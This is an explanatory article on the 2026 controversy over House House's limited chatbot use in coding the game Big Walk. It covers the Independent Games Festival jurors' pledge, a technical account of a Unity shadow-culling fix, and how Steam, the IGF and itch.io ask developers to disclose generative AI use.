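# The dispute over House House's use of AI in the game Big Walk

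## The game, the studio and what happened in November 2026

*Big Walk* is a co-operative video game by House House, a small independent studio in Melbourne, Australia. It came out on 4 August 2026, sold two million copies in under eight weeks and earned some of the year's best reviews. On 10 November 2026, House House said publicly that, late in development, its developers had asked AI chatbots technical questions and incorporated a little of the answers into the game's code. Hours earlier, 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival, an awards competition that *Big Walk* had entered, had announced that they would not vote for any game that uses generative AI. The dispute that followed is about what developers should disclose about such tools, and to whom, and whether a game should lose a prize or its players' goodwill over so small a use.

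### House House and its games

Nico Disseldorp, Jake Strasser, Stuart Gillespie-Cook and Michael McMaster founded House House in 2014. Their second game, *Untitled Goose Game* (2019), in which the player is a goose tormenting the residents of a village, made them famous. It sold a million copies in about three months and won Game of the Year at both the D.I.C.E. Awards and the Game Developers Choice Awards. Panic, an American software company that also publishes games, funded and marketed it and let the studio keep the rights. Panic is also the publisher of *Big Walk*. Income from *Untitled Goose Game* sustained House House during and after the pandemic. The studio has stayed tiny, and Kalonica Quigley, who joined during the making of *Big Walk*, is its fifth member. The team expected the new game to take three years at most, but it took six.

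In *Big Walk*, two to twelve players wander together through Australian bushland, a loose scale model of Wilsons Promontory, a national park in Victoria. Voices carry only a short way, so players who drift apart lose each other, and after dark they need torches to see anyone. They can wave, write on whiteboards, talk by walkie-talkie or fire a flare. Most of the puzzles need several people, and many prevent ordinary speech, so players have to mime, sing or invent a code. The setting took a lot of slow work by hand. Quigley made between 80 and 100 models of plants native to the promontory, and the sound designer Em Halberstadt spent days there recording birds and sand. The dispute does not concern this content, because House House says it used no generative AI in the game outside the code.

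The game runs on Windows, macOS, the PlayStation 5 and the Nintendo Switch 2. On Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, it has 91 out of 100 for Windows and PlayStation and 78 for the Switch 2, where at least one reviewer complained of low frame rates. Panic announced a million sales after six days. By the autumn critics were discussing it as a possible game of the year, and *How Big Walk inspired a new wave of debate on genAI* (Marshall, 2026) still called it a contender on 12 November, during the dispute.

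House House also had a reputation for taking political positions even when they cost it money. Since 2020 it has pledged at least one per cent of its income to Indigenous groups. On 15 October 2026 it said it had kept *Big Walk* off Microsoft's Xbox consoles in support of the Palestinian-led boycott movement, which lists Xbox as a priority target. The announcement about AI came 26 days later (Santos, 2026, *The Big Walk to the middle-ground*). Some of the people who felt let down in November complained partly about the contrast between the two announcements.

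### Chatbots, Steam and the festival

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in large collections of existing work. A large language model, or LLM, is a generative AI system trained on text and code that can answer questions and write programs. A chatbot is a program that lets people converse with an LLM. A programmer can describe a bug to a chatbot in ordinary words and get back an explanation, a suggestion or some code, any of which may be wrong. The programmer can then paste in the code, rewrite it or keep only the idea. House House used chatbots mainly to research problems, and in some cases copied snippets as a starting point for its own code.

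The American company Valve runs Steam, an online shop for computer games. Each game's page carries reviews by buyers and, if the developer has filed one, a statement about the use of AI. *Big Walk*'s page had no such statement. House House later explained that this was because Valve does not ask about code or chatbots.

The Independent Games Festival (IGF) presents annual awards to independent games at the Game Developers Conference. Developers pay to enter. Judges assess the entries, and each juror sits on the panel for one award. Press reports used the two words more or less interchangeably, but the pledge came from jurors, while much of what is known about the quarrel behind it comes from a judge.

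### From the festival entry to the pledge

House House first disclosed its use of AI in its entry for the 2027 festival, which was visible to judges and jurors but not to players. One of the judges described the resulting discussion in Possibility Space's *In Defence Of Giving A Shit* (2026), a blog post of 10 November. In the judge's experience, most games' discussion threads get four or five comments, but each year one becomes heated and normally reaches about 15. The *Big Walk* thread had 90 when the judge first opened it and, as the judge recalls, about 150 at the end.

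That is the account of one judge, who is not neutral. The judge opposes having such games in the festival and thought much of what colleagues wrote in the thread was nonsense. But the signatories of the pledge also described "fairly intense discussion and disagreement" among judges and jurors, so the quarrel is not in doubt. It is less clear how long it lasted. The judge placed the judging "a few weeks" before 10 November, which would put the private argument somewhere in October. *Big Walk* was far from the only entry involved. According to Possibility Space, a huge number of games declared some use of AI, including games by prominent independent developers who had not mentioned it in public.

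The argument became public on Monday 9 November, when the games news site Aftermath reported at 6:28 pm New York time on a jurors' statement circulating on Bluesky. *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game That Uses* (Plunkett, 2026) reproduces the statement. Its 19 signatories, including the game designer Sam Barlow and the writer Austin Walker, declined to vote for games that use generative AI "in any capacity", expressly including code. They said they were responding to a significant increase in entries developed with such tools. The festival's leadership had approved the statement's release, but the signatories stressed that they did not speak for the festival or the whole jury, and that many fellow jurors had serious reservations about the statement. They added that some others had been afraid to sign because of possible professional consequences. The trade site Vertical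 Slice reported the story nine minutes after Aftermath. Its article, *We feel responsible to push past defeatism* (Kerr, 2026), presents the statement as a call on the organisers to adopt a policy against AI.

The jurors named no game, but people on social media named *Big Walk* within a few hours. Plunkett (2026), in *Big Walk Used AI In 'The Final Stretch' Of Development*, described it as one of the biggest contributors to the disagreement among judges and jurors, and possibly the biggest. Game Informer went further, calling the game "a reason" for the jurors' stance in the summary of its report, *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code* (LeBlanc, 2026). Both descriptions fit the judge's story of the 150 comments, but they don't establish that there would have been no pledge without *Big Walk*, and the signatories themselves cited the number of entries rather than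 any single one. Still, an acclaimed game by a much-liked studio was bound to be the hardest case for anyone who wanted to apply a strict rule, and so the most likely to be argued over at length.

### The studio's statement

Aftermath published House House's reply at 1:32 a.m. New York time, seven hours and four minutes after the first story. In Melbourne, the first report appeared at about 10:30 a.m. on 10 November and the second at about 5:30 p.m. Santos, quoting Aftermath's report, says the studio replied by email.

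The studio also put the full statement on the FAQ page of the game's website, as GamesRadar+ reported in *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use*. A Dutch report, *Big Walk heeft een beetje AI gebruikt tijdens ontwikkeling* (Evelyne, 2026), used screenshots to date the addition to after 23 October. That leaves a window of more than two weeks, but House House wrote that it was posting the disclosure because it "has become a matter of public interest", which would have made little sense before the pledge.

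House House began its statement by saying that it had used LLMs "sparingly", late in development, for difficult technical problems and bugs, most of them in code written by other companies. It gave a fix to the game's shadows as an example and estimated that "well under 0.1%" of the game's code was connected to this use. It added that it had first written a version of this account for its IGF entry.

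*House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*, by Demonxz95, reproduces the rest of the studio's statement in full. It gives the studio's own views, and is unusual for a company facing criticism. House House did not defend the tools. It wrote that the disclosure was neither an endorsement of them nor an argument for using them, "however minimal" the use. It also worried that "voluntary disclosures like this might contribute to the normalisation of this technology", or to its treatment as "inevitable". The studio put "inevitable" in sceptical quotation marks, as the jurors had a few hours before.

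The studio did not explain how a disclosure would normalise AI use. Presumably it worried that when admired developers mention in passing that they asked a chatbot for help, others conclude that everyone does it and that holding out is pointless. That worry is hard to reconcile with the position House House says it supports. A juror who wants to withhold a vote from games that use generative AI can usually do so only if studios disclose it, because a few lines of adapted code leave no visible trace in a game. Silence would have avoided giving the public an example of AI use by a respected studio, but it would also have hidden from objectors the information they needed to act on their objection.

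House House then expressed support for people working to contain the damage it believes generative AI does to games and the wider world, and apologised that its own use "may not meet their standards". This apology was narrower than some headlines suggested. *Big Walk developer House House apologises for generative AI usage* (Kerr, 2026) described it as an apology for the use itself, but House House apologised only to those people, for possibly falling short of their standards. It did not call the use wrong. Nor did it apologise to buyers for selling the game for three months and six days without publicly mentioning the AI use, a delay it explained only by reference to Steam.

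House House was blunter about its own management. It wrote that *Big Walk* had been made without an internal policy on AI, and that "we consider that lack of policy a failure". The failure it admitted was the missing policy, not the use of chatbots. A studio of five, most of whom had worked together for over a decade, might understandably never have written one down, and the project began around 2020, before chatbots of this kind were in general use. But without a policy, anyone tracking down a bug in the last months before release had only their own judgement to go by. House House promised to work on "a more comprehensive policy going forwards" but did not indicate what it would permit.

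### The coverage, and the weeks after

By the end of 10 November most of the large English-language games sites had covered the story. The early reports relied on the same two documents, the jurors' statement and the studio's, and differed mainly in what they put first. PC Gamer, in *Big Walk developer reveals it used generative AI 'sparingly'*, led with the studio's word "sparingly" and its estimate of the share of code involved. GamesRadar+ put refunds and negative Steam reviews in its headline. Opinion pieces followed within hours, including a long conversation among Kotaku's staff published the same day, *A Big Talk About Big Walk's AI Fallout* (Parrish, 2026). On 11 November Evelyne told Dutch readers that the game now looked likely to go without an IGF prize. A day later GamesRadar+ reported that the Steam reviews were recovering, in *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics "need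 to get…"*.

Other awards bodies went on honouring the game. *Big Walk* won the Critics' Choice prize at the Golden Joystick Awards, whose results were out by 11 November, though the critics may well have decided before the dispute began. The nominations for The Game Awards, the industry's most widely watched ceremony, are stronger evidence because they came out on 17 November, a week after the disclosure, though the panel may have chosen them some time before that. *Big Walk* is nominated for best independent game, best family game, best multiplayer game, and Games for Impact, a category for games with a social message.

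On 1 December the situation at the IGF had not changed since the jurors acted three weeks earlier. Popular AI's *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (2026) noted that the festival had not announced any disqualification. The 19 signatories had said how they would use their votes, and the festival had left the other jurors free to vote according to their own tastes and values.

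## What the chatbot contributed to the game's code

Nearly everything the public knows about how chatbots helped with *Big Walk* comes from one paragraph of House House's statement, which describes a familiar kind of bug in the game's shadows. House House chose the example and did not publish the code of the fix. But the account is specific, and readers can compare it with the technical documentation of Unity, the game's engine. An engine is ready-made software for jobs that most games share, such as drawing the scene or playing sounds.

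### How an engine draws shadows

House House used Unity's Universal Render Pipeline (URP), one of several render pipelines Unity lets developers choose from. Unity's manual defines a render pipeline as a series of operations that take the contents of a scene and display them on a screen.

Pipelines of this sort usually draw the sun's shadows in two steps. First the computer draws the scene as seen from the sun and records, in an image called a shadow map, how far the light travels in each direction before it hits something. Then it draws the player's view, darkening any patch of ground that lies farther from the sun than the distance in the shadow map, because something stands in between.

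Any object that can block light in the first step is a shadow caster. Each caster takes time to draw, and Unity's *Optimize shadow rendering in URP* lists the number of visible shadow casters first among the factors that affect shadow rendering time. Programmers therefore try to leave out objects that don't affect the picture, a technique called culling.

Culling is simple for the picture itself, because the computer can skip whatever is outside the camera's view, but it is harder for shadows. If the sun is behind a tree that stands behind the player, the tree's shadow may fall across the grass in front. If the engine skipped the tree, its shadow would vanish whenever the player turned away from the tree. A developer using Unreal Engine, Unity's main rival, had this problem in a project with thousands of objects across four houses. In the forum thread *More precise control over disabling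 dynamic shadow casting*, the developer accepted that objects out of view should still cast shadows, since one would want to see a building's shadow even without seeing the building, but asked for a way to turn this off for individual objects.

So a pipeline needs another rule for shadow casters, usually distance. In URP, the developer sets a maximum shadow distance, which also affects how many casters the computer has to draw. Shadows beyond that distance disappear, and Unity suggests using fog to hide this.

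### Why the trouble came at sunrise and sunset

On flat ground, the length of a shadow is the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A ten-metre tree casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees, a shadow of about 114 metres at 5 degrees, and one of about 573 metres at 1 degree. As the sun goes down, objects farther away can therefore cast shadows into the player's view. *Light.layerShadowCullDistances*, a page of Unity's documentation, warns that many objects may need to cast shadows at low light angles, which takes a lot of rendering work. *Big Walk* is set in a landscape full of trees and shrubs, and has a sunrise and a sunset.

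A distance limit ought to contain the problem. According to House House, however, URP applied its limit only in the direction in which the camera was facing. The difference is easiest to see in a formula. Let **p** be the position of an object relative to the camera, and **f** an arrow of length one pointing straight ahead. The object's forward distance is then the dot product **p** · **f**, which is positive for objects in front of the camera and negative for objects behind it. With a limit of 100 metres, the engine leaves out any caster for which

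**p** · **f** > 100.

A tree 400 metres straight ahead has a forward distance of 400, so the engine skips it. A tree 400 metres straight behind has a forward distance of −400, which is less than 100, so the engine draws it. It would draw a tree any distance behind for the same reason, which is what House House meant when it wrote that casters behind the player were "being rendered at an infinite distance".

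House House wanted to cull casters by their distance from the camera, regardless of direction. That rule leaves out a caster when the length of **p** is more than 100, so it would exclude everything outside a sphere around the camera, including both distant trees.

House House did not explain why the slowdown lasted only about 20 seconds at a time, but the sun's angle may explain it. When the sun is high, distant objects cast short shadows, so an engine can rule out most of them from the direction of the light alone. That test stops helping when the sun is near the horizon, and the game had no distance limit for objects behind the player. If this is right, the game would have run worst for players with their backs to the sun. An Unreal Engine developer described the same pattern in *DirectionalLight ShadowDepths performance (Cascaded shadow maps)*. With the light at a sunrise angle, the frame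 rate dropped hugely when the camera faced the way the light was pointing, and even the smallest details were going into the shadow map. A low sun slows rendering in other engines too, so the bug is not a sign that House House was unusually careless.

### How House House found the fix

House House says that the game ran "50% slower" during those 20 seconds. The studio gave no frame rates, and the phrase could mean either that each frame took 50% longer to draw or that the game drew half as many frames. If the game normally draws 60 frames a second, each frame takes 16.7 milliseconds. On the first reading, the shadows behind the player would have added 8.3 milliseconds to each frame, for a total of 25, and lowered the rate to 40 frames a second. On the second, they would have added 16.7 milliseconds, for a total of 33.3, and lowered the rate to 30. Most players would notice either drop. The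 two might even look the same on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second and waits for complete frames, because a frame that takes 25 milliseconds misses one refresh and isn't shown until the next.

The developers first researched the problem "extensively" and read the code of URP, which Unity distributes in readable form, but found no solution. They then asked an engineer at Unity, who consulted others and concluded that what they wanted was impossible. After that, they asked a chatbot. Following a few dead ends, it suggested a possible fix, which the developers had to modify extensively. The result worked and came to about ten lines of code inside URP.

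When an engineer at the company that makes URP called this impossible, they may have meant that it was impossible with the settings URP offers, which is the natural way to take a customer's question. House House did it in ten lines by changing URP itself. A company has good reason not to recommend that, since the customer then has to carry the change over to each new version.

The order of events in House House's account suggests that the developers had already diagnosed the problem when they turned to the chatbot. They knew that the slowdown came from shadow casters behind the player and that URP was measuring distance in only one direction. Diagnosis is often most of the work in debugging. But they didn't know how to make URP measure differently, and the chatbot gave them an idea for doing so after people who knew more about Unity had failed to. Popular AI rightly stresses that the programmer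 still had to decide which parts of the suggestion to keep and build them into Unity's code. The chatbot's part was not trivial, though, because by the studio's own account it got the developers unstuck.

The bug also suited a chatbot because a developer could quickly spot a wrong answer by pasting in the suggestion, setting the game's clock to sunset and looking at the frame rate. It is harder to check whether the fix removes shadows that players ought to see. Unity itself has had this problem. Engines often split the view by distance into several zones, known as cascades, each with its own shadow map. They use a sphere around each zone to decide which shadow-casting objects to include. According to Unity's *ScriptableCullingParameters.conservativeEnclosingSphere*, one way of calculating the spheres makes them too small, so the engine wrongly drops objects at the corners. The safer calculation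 may make the shadows coarser. Details like these could account for the extensive modification, but House House did not say what it changed. Popular AI points out that without the patch, nobody can check how much of the chatbot's suggestion was kept or reproduce the gain in speed.

### Could House House have fixed it without AI?

Unity's documentation describes a setting that looks very much like what House House needed. A developer can sort the objects in a scene into as many as 32 layers and give each layer its own maximum distance for casting shadows. In Unity's sample code, tiny objects stop casting shadows at 5 metres, small things at 15 and trees at 100. By default the engine measures these distances to a flat plane aligned with the camera, which sounds like the fault House House described. But Unity's *Camera.layerCullSpherical* documents a switch that replaces the plane with a sphere,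 for shadows as well. A bug report, Unity's *Light.layerShadowCullDistances() has no effect when using Spot and Point Lights*, dates the shadow setting to the 2018 versions of the engine. The reporter complained that it works only for directional lights, which developers use for the sun, and Unity said this was by design.

In theory, a programmer could have solved the problem with a short script and no chatbot, but it is unclear whether the setting works in URP. In Unity's programmable pipelines, the pipeline's own code controls how the engine culls. Catlike Coding's tutorial *Directional Shadows* shows a custom pipeline that gets the camera's culling parameters and sets the shadow distance in them before the engine culls. A Unity option can therefore have no effect, or a different one, under a particular pipeline. House House's developers had read the URP code, and an engineer at Unity was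 asking colleagues on their behalf. It seems likelier that the documented setting did not solve the problem in their game than that several competent people overlooked it, though such oversights do happen.

Another Unity setting stops objects outside the camera's view from casting shadows, but it has drawbacks too. It would exclude the distant trees behind the player, but also nearby ones whose shadows should be visible. Unity's *Light.useViewFrustumForShadowCasterCull not working properly for Shadow Cascades* also reports that, in scenes with two or four cascades, a test object stayed out of the shadow map regardless of the setting. Unity later fixed this bug, so the result would depend on the version a studio used, and House House did not name its version.

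A studio can also take over the culling itself. Bouncyrock, which makes the tabletop role-playing program TaleSpire in Unity, did so for a different reason. Its method of drawing scenery gave Unity too little information to cull anything. According to *TaleSpire Dev Log 294*, the studio used a part of Unity that accepts developers' own culling code to draw the shadows and handled the rest of the drawing itself, a combination it called a "hybrid monstrosity". This takes far more work than writing ten lines of code, and it is a lot to take on in the last months before release for something that affects 20 seconds at sunset.

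The easiest solution would have been to compromise on the look of the game. House House could presumably have switched off shadows for the smaller plants, or faded out all shadows before the sun got too low. Keeping the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon instead of 1 would have cut the longest shadows to a fifth of their length. House House could almost certainly have released *Big Walk* without the chatbot's help, but with a rougher or plainer sunset.

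None of these alternatives has been proven to work in *Big Walk*. A programmer who claims to have solved the problem without AI would need to show the solution working in URP, in the same version of Unity and in a landscape of similar size, with the sun on the horizon and the camera facing away from it. Even that would show only that a solution existed, not that a team of five would have found it in time. House House described the order in which it tried things and never claimed that only a chatbot could have helped.

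### What "well under 0.1%" covers

The ten lines concern the shadow bug, which House House gave as one example of the "issues" it had researched with chatbots. It gave no number of lines for the others. Some writers have nonetheless treated the ten lines as the total. Demonxz95 wrote that House House had clarified that "only about 10 lines" were involved, and Jay (2026), in *Actually, it's about ethics in video games engine debugging*, summed up the studio's disclosure as "roughly ten lines of engine code".

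The studio's "well under 0.1%" is the only figure for the total, and it cannot be converted into a number of lines because House House has not published the size of its code. If *Big Walk* has 50,000 lines, 0.1% is 50 lines. The shadow fix accounts for ten of them, which leaves room for at most four more fixes of that size, and fewer if the share is well under 0.1%. If the game has 500,000 lines, 0.1% is 500 lines, which leaves room for almost 50 more. The studio's figure is therefore consistent with either a handful of fixes or several dozen, which would suggest rather different habits of using the chatbot.

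The figure also depends on what counts as *Big Walk*'s code. House House wrote that its developers had modified snippets "into game code", but it said the shadow fix was in URP, which Unity wrote. The estimate might therefore leave out the studio's best-known use of a chatbot if it covers only code by House House. Including URP would increase the total, so the same number of AI-assisted lines would make up a smaller share. For instance, adding 100,000 lines of engine code to a game of 50,000 would raise the maximum number of AI-assisted lines from 50 to 150.

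A programmer following the same chatbot advice could change either the game's code or the engine's, depending on the technique used. In its reference pages for URP, Unity tells developers who simply want to extend the existing renderers to consider a separate add-on first. Such an add-on would normally sit among the studio's own files rather than the engine's.

House House's estimate was probably rough, since without an AI policy its developers may have kept no record of what they asked or pasted. But the estimate was worded broadly. Code that "had anything to do with" chatbots could include lines that a developer wrote by hand after reading an explanation. PC Gamer's headline narrowed this to the share that "was actually coded using LLMs", which would exclude those lines, so the studio's broader wording is the better one to use.

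No version of the figure measures how much the chatbot helped the studio. A programmer may spend a week finding out which line to change and a minute changing it. Before anyone asked a chatbot about the shadow fix, the developers did their own research, read URP's code and inquired at Unity. The fix came to about ten lines. If a chatbot wrote 1,000 lines of routine code that any programmer on the team could have written in a few days, that contribution would be about 100 times as large by line count, but a studio might well value it less.

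### Explanations, snippets and whole features

Programmers use chatbots in very different ways. The most limited is asking for an explanation. For example, a developer pastes in an error message, reads what it means and writes the fix without further help. None of the chatbot's output goes into the game, although the developer might not have found the fix without it. House House's research into third-party code was broadly this kind of use.

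A developer can also adapt a snippet from the chatbot's reply. Some of the LLM's output then goes into the program, at least as a first draft, and how much remains depends on the editing. House House sometimes did this too. The shadow fix falls somewhere between research and adapting a snippet. The developers were looking for an idea, got a suggestion, and changed it so much that it may be hard to say who wrote the final ten lines.

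Having an LLM write a whole feature is a much bigger step. The developer describes a feature, such as an inventory or a menu, the LLM writes the code, and the developer tests the result and asks for changes, sometimes without reading the code closely. People call the extreme form "vibe coding". Hawking (2026) contrasted House House's use with a vibe-coded game full of AI-generated assets in *A Tiny Bit of AI Has Created a Big Problem*, but noted that the jurors' words "in any capacity" cover both. Nothing in House House's account suggests that it had LLMs write features, and an estimate well under 0.1% leaves little room for them unless the program is very large.

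These differences affect how informative a percentage is, whether or not they should matter to a juror or a buyer. A line count is a reasonable measure for whole features, where the LLM writes the code that ends up in the game. It is a doubtful measure for snippets, because someone has to decide when a rewritten line no longer counts as the chatbot's. If a studio used a chatbot only for explanations, a strict count of copied lines would be zero, even if the studio asked about every bug.

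## What Steam and the festival asked developers to declare

House House told the Independent Games Festival (IGF) about its use of chatbots, but not buyers. The studio says this is because the festival invited a disclosure and Steam didn't. That is broadly right, although Valve's rule is less clear about code than the studio suggested, and the studio could have told buyers anyway.

The festival's jurors and its judges, who typically number between 250 and 300, learned of House House's AI use at least eight weeks before players did. According to IGF's *Game Submission Info & FAQ*, entries for the 2027 festival opened on 10 August 2026, six days after *Big Walk* came out, and closed on 13 September. House House presumably wrote its declaration in those five weeks. Players could first read a version of it on 10 November.

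### How Steam's rule changed

Valve reviews each game before it goes on sale, and developers must first fill in a questionnaire called the Content Survey. On 10 January 2024, Valve announced that the survey would have a new section on generative AI, according to *Valve announces AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. In an announcement quoted by the trade site Game Developer, Valve told developers that the change would let it release "the vast majority of games" that use the technology, which implies that it had been rejecting some.

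The original wording of Valve's *Content Survey* required developers who had "used AI services during development" to describe the use in detail. Valve distinguished pre-generated content, which developers make with AI tools before release, from live-generated content, which an AI system produces during play. Its examples of pre-generated content were "art/code/sound/etc", so the rule expressly covered code.

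Much of this first rule concerned legal risk. Valve reminded developers that they had promised not to ship illegal or infringing material, and said it would check AI output against that promise as it does all other content. Developers of games with live-generated content also had to explain what would stop the system from producing illegal material. Concern about infringement is a reason to ask about code as well as art, since copied code can also infringe someone's rights.

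Two years later Valve narrowed the rule. In January 2026 the newsletter GameDiscoverCo noticed new wording on the form, and PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* and other outlets then reported it. Valve acknowledged that many development environments have built-in AI tools, and wrote that "efficiency gains" from them were "not the focus of this section". GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the section as concerning content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation. PCGamesN noted that the section also covers marketing material, the game's Steam page and what Valve calls community assets.

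The form has two questions, according to The Nerd Stash's summary. The first is whether developers used generative AI to make content for the game or its marketing in advance. The second is whether the game generates content or code during play. Only the second question mentions code, and it doesn't apply to *Big Walk*. A studio releasing the same game in 2025 would have had to describe the ten lines in its shadow code, but by August 2026 it probably no longer had to.

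Valve's text suggests only that code and chatbot use probably need not be disclosed. House House's statement that Steam "does not request disclosure of code or chatbot usage" is firmer than anything in Valve's wording. Popular AI points out that the debugging fits Valve's description of efficiency tools but that Valve gives no blanket exemption for generated code. Code does ship with a game, and whether players "consume" it is open to interpretation, since they run it but don't look at it or listen to it. Valve's remark about efficiency also refers to tools built into development software, which doesn't quite describe a chatbot in a browser window. Still, House House's reading was the natural one. Every example Valve gives of disclosable content is something a player sees, hears or reads, and the trade press understood the change the same way. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on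 the use of AI*, for instance, took it to mean that Valve has no interest in such tools.

Valve seems content with a narrow rule. At an event for independent developers on 27 October 2026, two weeks before the dispute, Tom Giardino of its Steam business team said Valve would not restrict AI-made games or act as a gatekeeper over developers' tools (Output Lag, *Valve won't ban AI-made games*, 2026).

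Many game workers would prefer a broader rule. Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, cites a March 2026 survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz in which 88.4% of game workers supported disclosure and nearly half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume. Those who disagreed also complained that Steam disclosures are vague. A typical disclosure says that AI tools helped create some of the content and that someone then reviewed it. Buyers can't tell which assets the developer means, how many there are or how much the review changed. House House's statement, which Valve had not asked for, is much more informative.

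### The festival's entry form

The judge who writes at Possibility Space says that the IGF required entrants to declare "any and all AI use", and contrasts this with Steam's narrower rule. But House House calls its disclosure "a suggested part" of the submission, which would make it optional.

The exact wording of the form would settle this, but neither account quotes it, and the festival's public page for entrants does not mention AI. The page covers matters such as deadlines, the $75 fee, judging and whether developers can update a game after entering. The official rules for the previous year's competition, in GDC's *Independent Games Festival (IGF)*, called for a "properly completed official entry form". If the 2027 rules repeat that phrase and the question about AI was compulsory, an entrant who used AI and left the question blank would have broken the rules.

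Both accounts could be honest. Entry forms often mix compulsory fields with recommended ones, and a judge sees only the completed answers. If the form used the word "should" when asking developers to describe any AI use, an entrant could have read it as a suggestion and a judge as a requirement. House House had some reason to prefer the milder word, because it makes the studio look more forthcoming. The judge, who thinks such games don't belong in the festival, had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the form required.

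Whether the declaration was compulsory matters mainly because it affects how much credit House House deserves for making it. If it was compulsory, the studio was only following the rules, but if it was optional, the studio volunteered information that harmed its chances of a prize. Either way, it gave festival judges a fuller answer than it gave anyone else.

A festival has sensible reasons to ask for more than a shop does. Valve says the survey helps it review games before release and helps customers see whether a game's content matches their expectations. Festival judges assess creative work, and some care how the developers made it. The IGF had left judges and jurors to make up their own minds about AI, so they needed to know who had used it.

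### Four cases under both rules

The table shows how the two versions of Steam's rule and the judge's description of the IGF form apply to four common situations. Where the wording is ambiguous, the entry gives the more likely reading.

| Use of generative AI | Steam, 2024 wording | Steam since January 2026 | IGF 2027, on the judge's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains a bug and the programmer writes the fix | Probably declare | No need to declare | Declare |
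| A programmer adapts a snippet from a chatbot | Declare | Probably no need | Declare |
| An artist uses a generated image as a placeholder and later removes it | Probably declare | No need, unless it appeared in marketing | Declare |
| The finished game has a generated voice | Declare | Declare | Declare |

House House's use of AI falls in the top two rows, where Steam's present rule and the festival's form differ most. A developer could comply fully with both and still give judges an answer that buyers never see.

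An AI placeholder is the riskiest case for a developer who wants to follow Valve's rule, because whether it must be disclosed depends on whether the developer remembers to remove it. Demonxz95 recalls that the makers of the role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* forgot to remove a piece of AI art they had used as a placeholder. A leftover image ships with the game, so it meets both halves of Valve's test if players can see it. The rule is less clear about a file that is in the build but never appears on screen. Valve tells developers to disclose all the adult content they upload, even if players can't reach it, but gives no such instruction for AI content.

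Some developers disclose more than they need to. Crystal Dynamics put an AI disclosure on the Steam page of its *Tomb Raider* remake, though it described the finished game's content as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* argues that Valve's rule didn't require a disclosure in that case. The article's title suggests that players reacted badly. The case also suggests that House House could have put its own statement on Steam if it had wanted to.

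### The other shops

House House mentioned only Steam when it explained why it had not disclosed its use of AI, though *Big Walk* is also sold for the Switch 2 and the PlayStation 5. Neither Nintendo nor Sony appears to have published a comparable disclosure rule for its shop, so buyers on those consoles had even less reason to expect a notice. The Epic Games Store, which competes with Steam on computers, showed no such disclosure in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

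The exception is itch.io, a shop popular with makers of small and experimental games. *Generative AI Disclosure tagging*, a public forum post by the itch.io administrator leafo (2024), sets out its rule. Developers state whether a project contains the results of generative AI and, if so, whether these are graphics, sound, text and dialogue, or code. Answering yes automatically adds an "AI Generated" tag to the game's page. A snippet copied from a chatbot would count, at least until the programmer had rewritten it so thoroughly that none of the chatbot's code remained. An explanation alone would not, because it leaves no result in the project. The itch.io form shows that a shop can ask about code without much trouble, and that Valve chose to ask a narrower question.

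### Who checks the answers

Valve checks disclosures to some extent. Its staff compare each developer's survey answers with the build and the store page, and on 3 November 2026 it told developers that its reviewers check whether AI use has been properly disclosed. Players can also report games to Valve, and for content that AI generates during play, Valve promised a way to report illegal material from within the game, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024). A developer who breaks the rules risks having the game removed from the store, according to *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, an interview published by the Swedish patent office, PRV.

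A reviewer might recognise a generated picture or voice but would be unlikely to spot ten adapted lines of rendering code. Reviewers are also short of time. Valve normally aims to test a build within three to five days, but it was taking up to 12 business days when it posted the November notice, according to VGC's *Steam says it's ‘running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026). Some of the builds it received had never been played through Steam.

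The festival is in an even weaker position. Possibility Space concedes that House House could have kept quiet, and that only a significant internal leak would then have revealed its use of AI. For code, both Steam and the festival therefore depend on developers telling the truth.

### A leak at Saber Interactive

Three months earlier, an accusation from inside a company had put another game's missing AI disclosure in the news. On 30 July 2026 the publisher Saber Interactive and the developer Unigine announced *Rideshare "Stimulator"*, a comic game about driving passengers around a city. On 11 August Stella Sacco, who said she had been its lead writer, wrote on Bluesky that Saber had replaced her with ChatGPT midway through development and that "all the passenger voices were AI too". The game's Steam page had no AI disclosure. According to GamesRadar+'s *Saber Interactive "replaced me with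 ChatGPT midway through development"*, Sacco also pointed to her own post from December 2023, more than two years before the game was announced, saying that ChatGPT had replaced her on a game at work.

Saber denied that it or Unigine had replaced any writers with AI. It said that real people had written the whole story and that its writing staff had tripled since 2023. Sacco replied that Saber had taken her off the project so that ChatGPT could write the remaining text, though she acknowledged that its plans might have changed after she left. Saber's chief executive, Matt Karch, then said that the company was using AI for "certain parts of the game" and would update the Steam page after settling the feature set, according to GamesRadar+'s *CEO of Space Marine 2 dev says upcoming driving game will get*.

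The two sides still disagree about the writing, but Karch conceded that the game uses AI and that its Steam page would need to change. If the voices in the finished game are generated, Valve's rule plainly covers them. Saber's defence was that the game had not come out yet. That is reasonable up to a point, because features do change, but Valve tells developers to complete the survey before they submit even the store page for review.

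House House had no such gap to explain under Steam's rule, and the studio itself was the first to put the facts in writing, in its festival entry. In both cases, customers could not have learned of the AI use from the store.

### Was the silence worse than the use?

For some people, the main grievance was that House House had not disclosed its use of AI. In the Kotaku staff conversation, Parrish asked, "Then why not tell us up front and give consumers the choice?" She thought many people would have accepted the statement House House eventually published, and that having no chance to choose felt far worse than the AI use itself. Her colleague Rebekah Valentine, who had championed the game, said she assumed plenty of games involve some AI, but she had not expected it in Big Walk because of the studio's past stances and its attention to handmade detail. Santos found the same feeling on social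 media and called it outrage at a "betrayal of omission".

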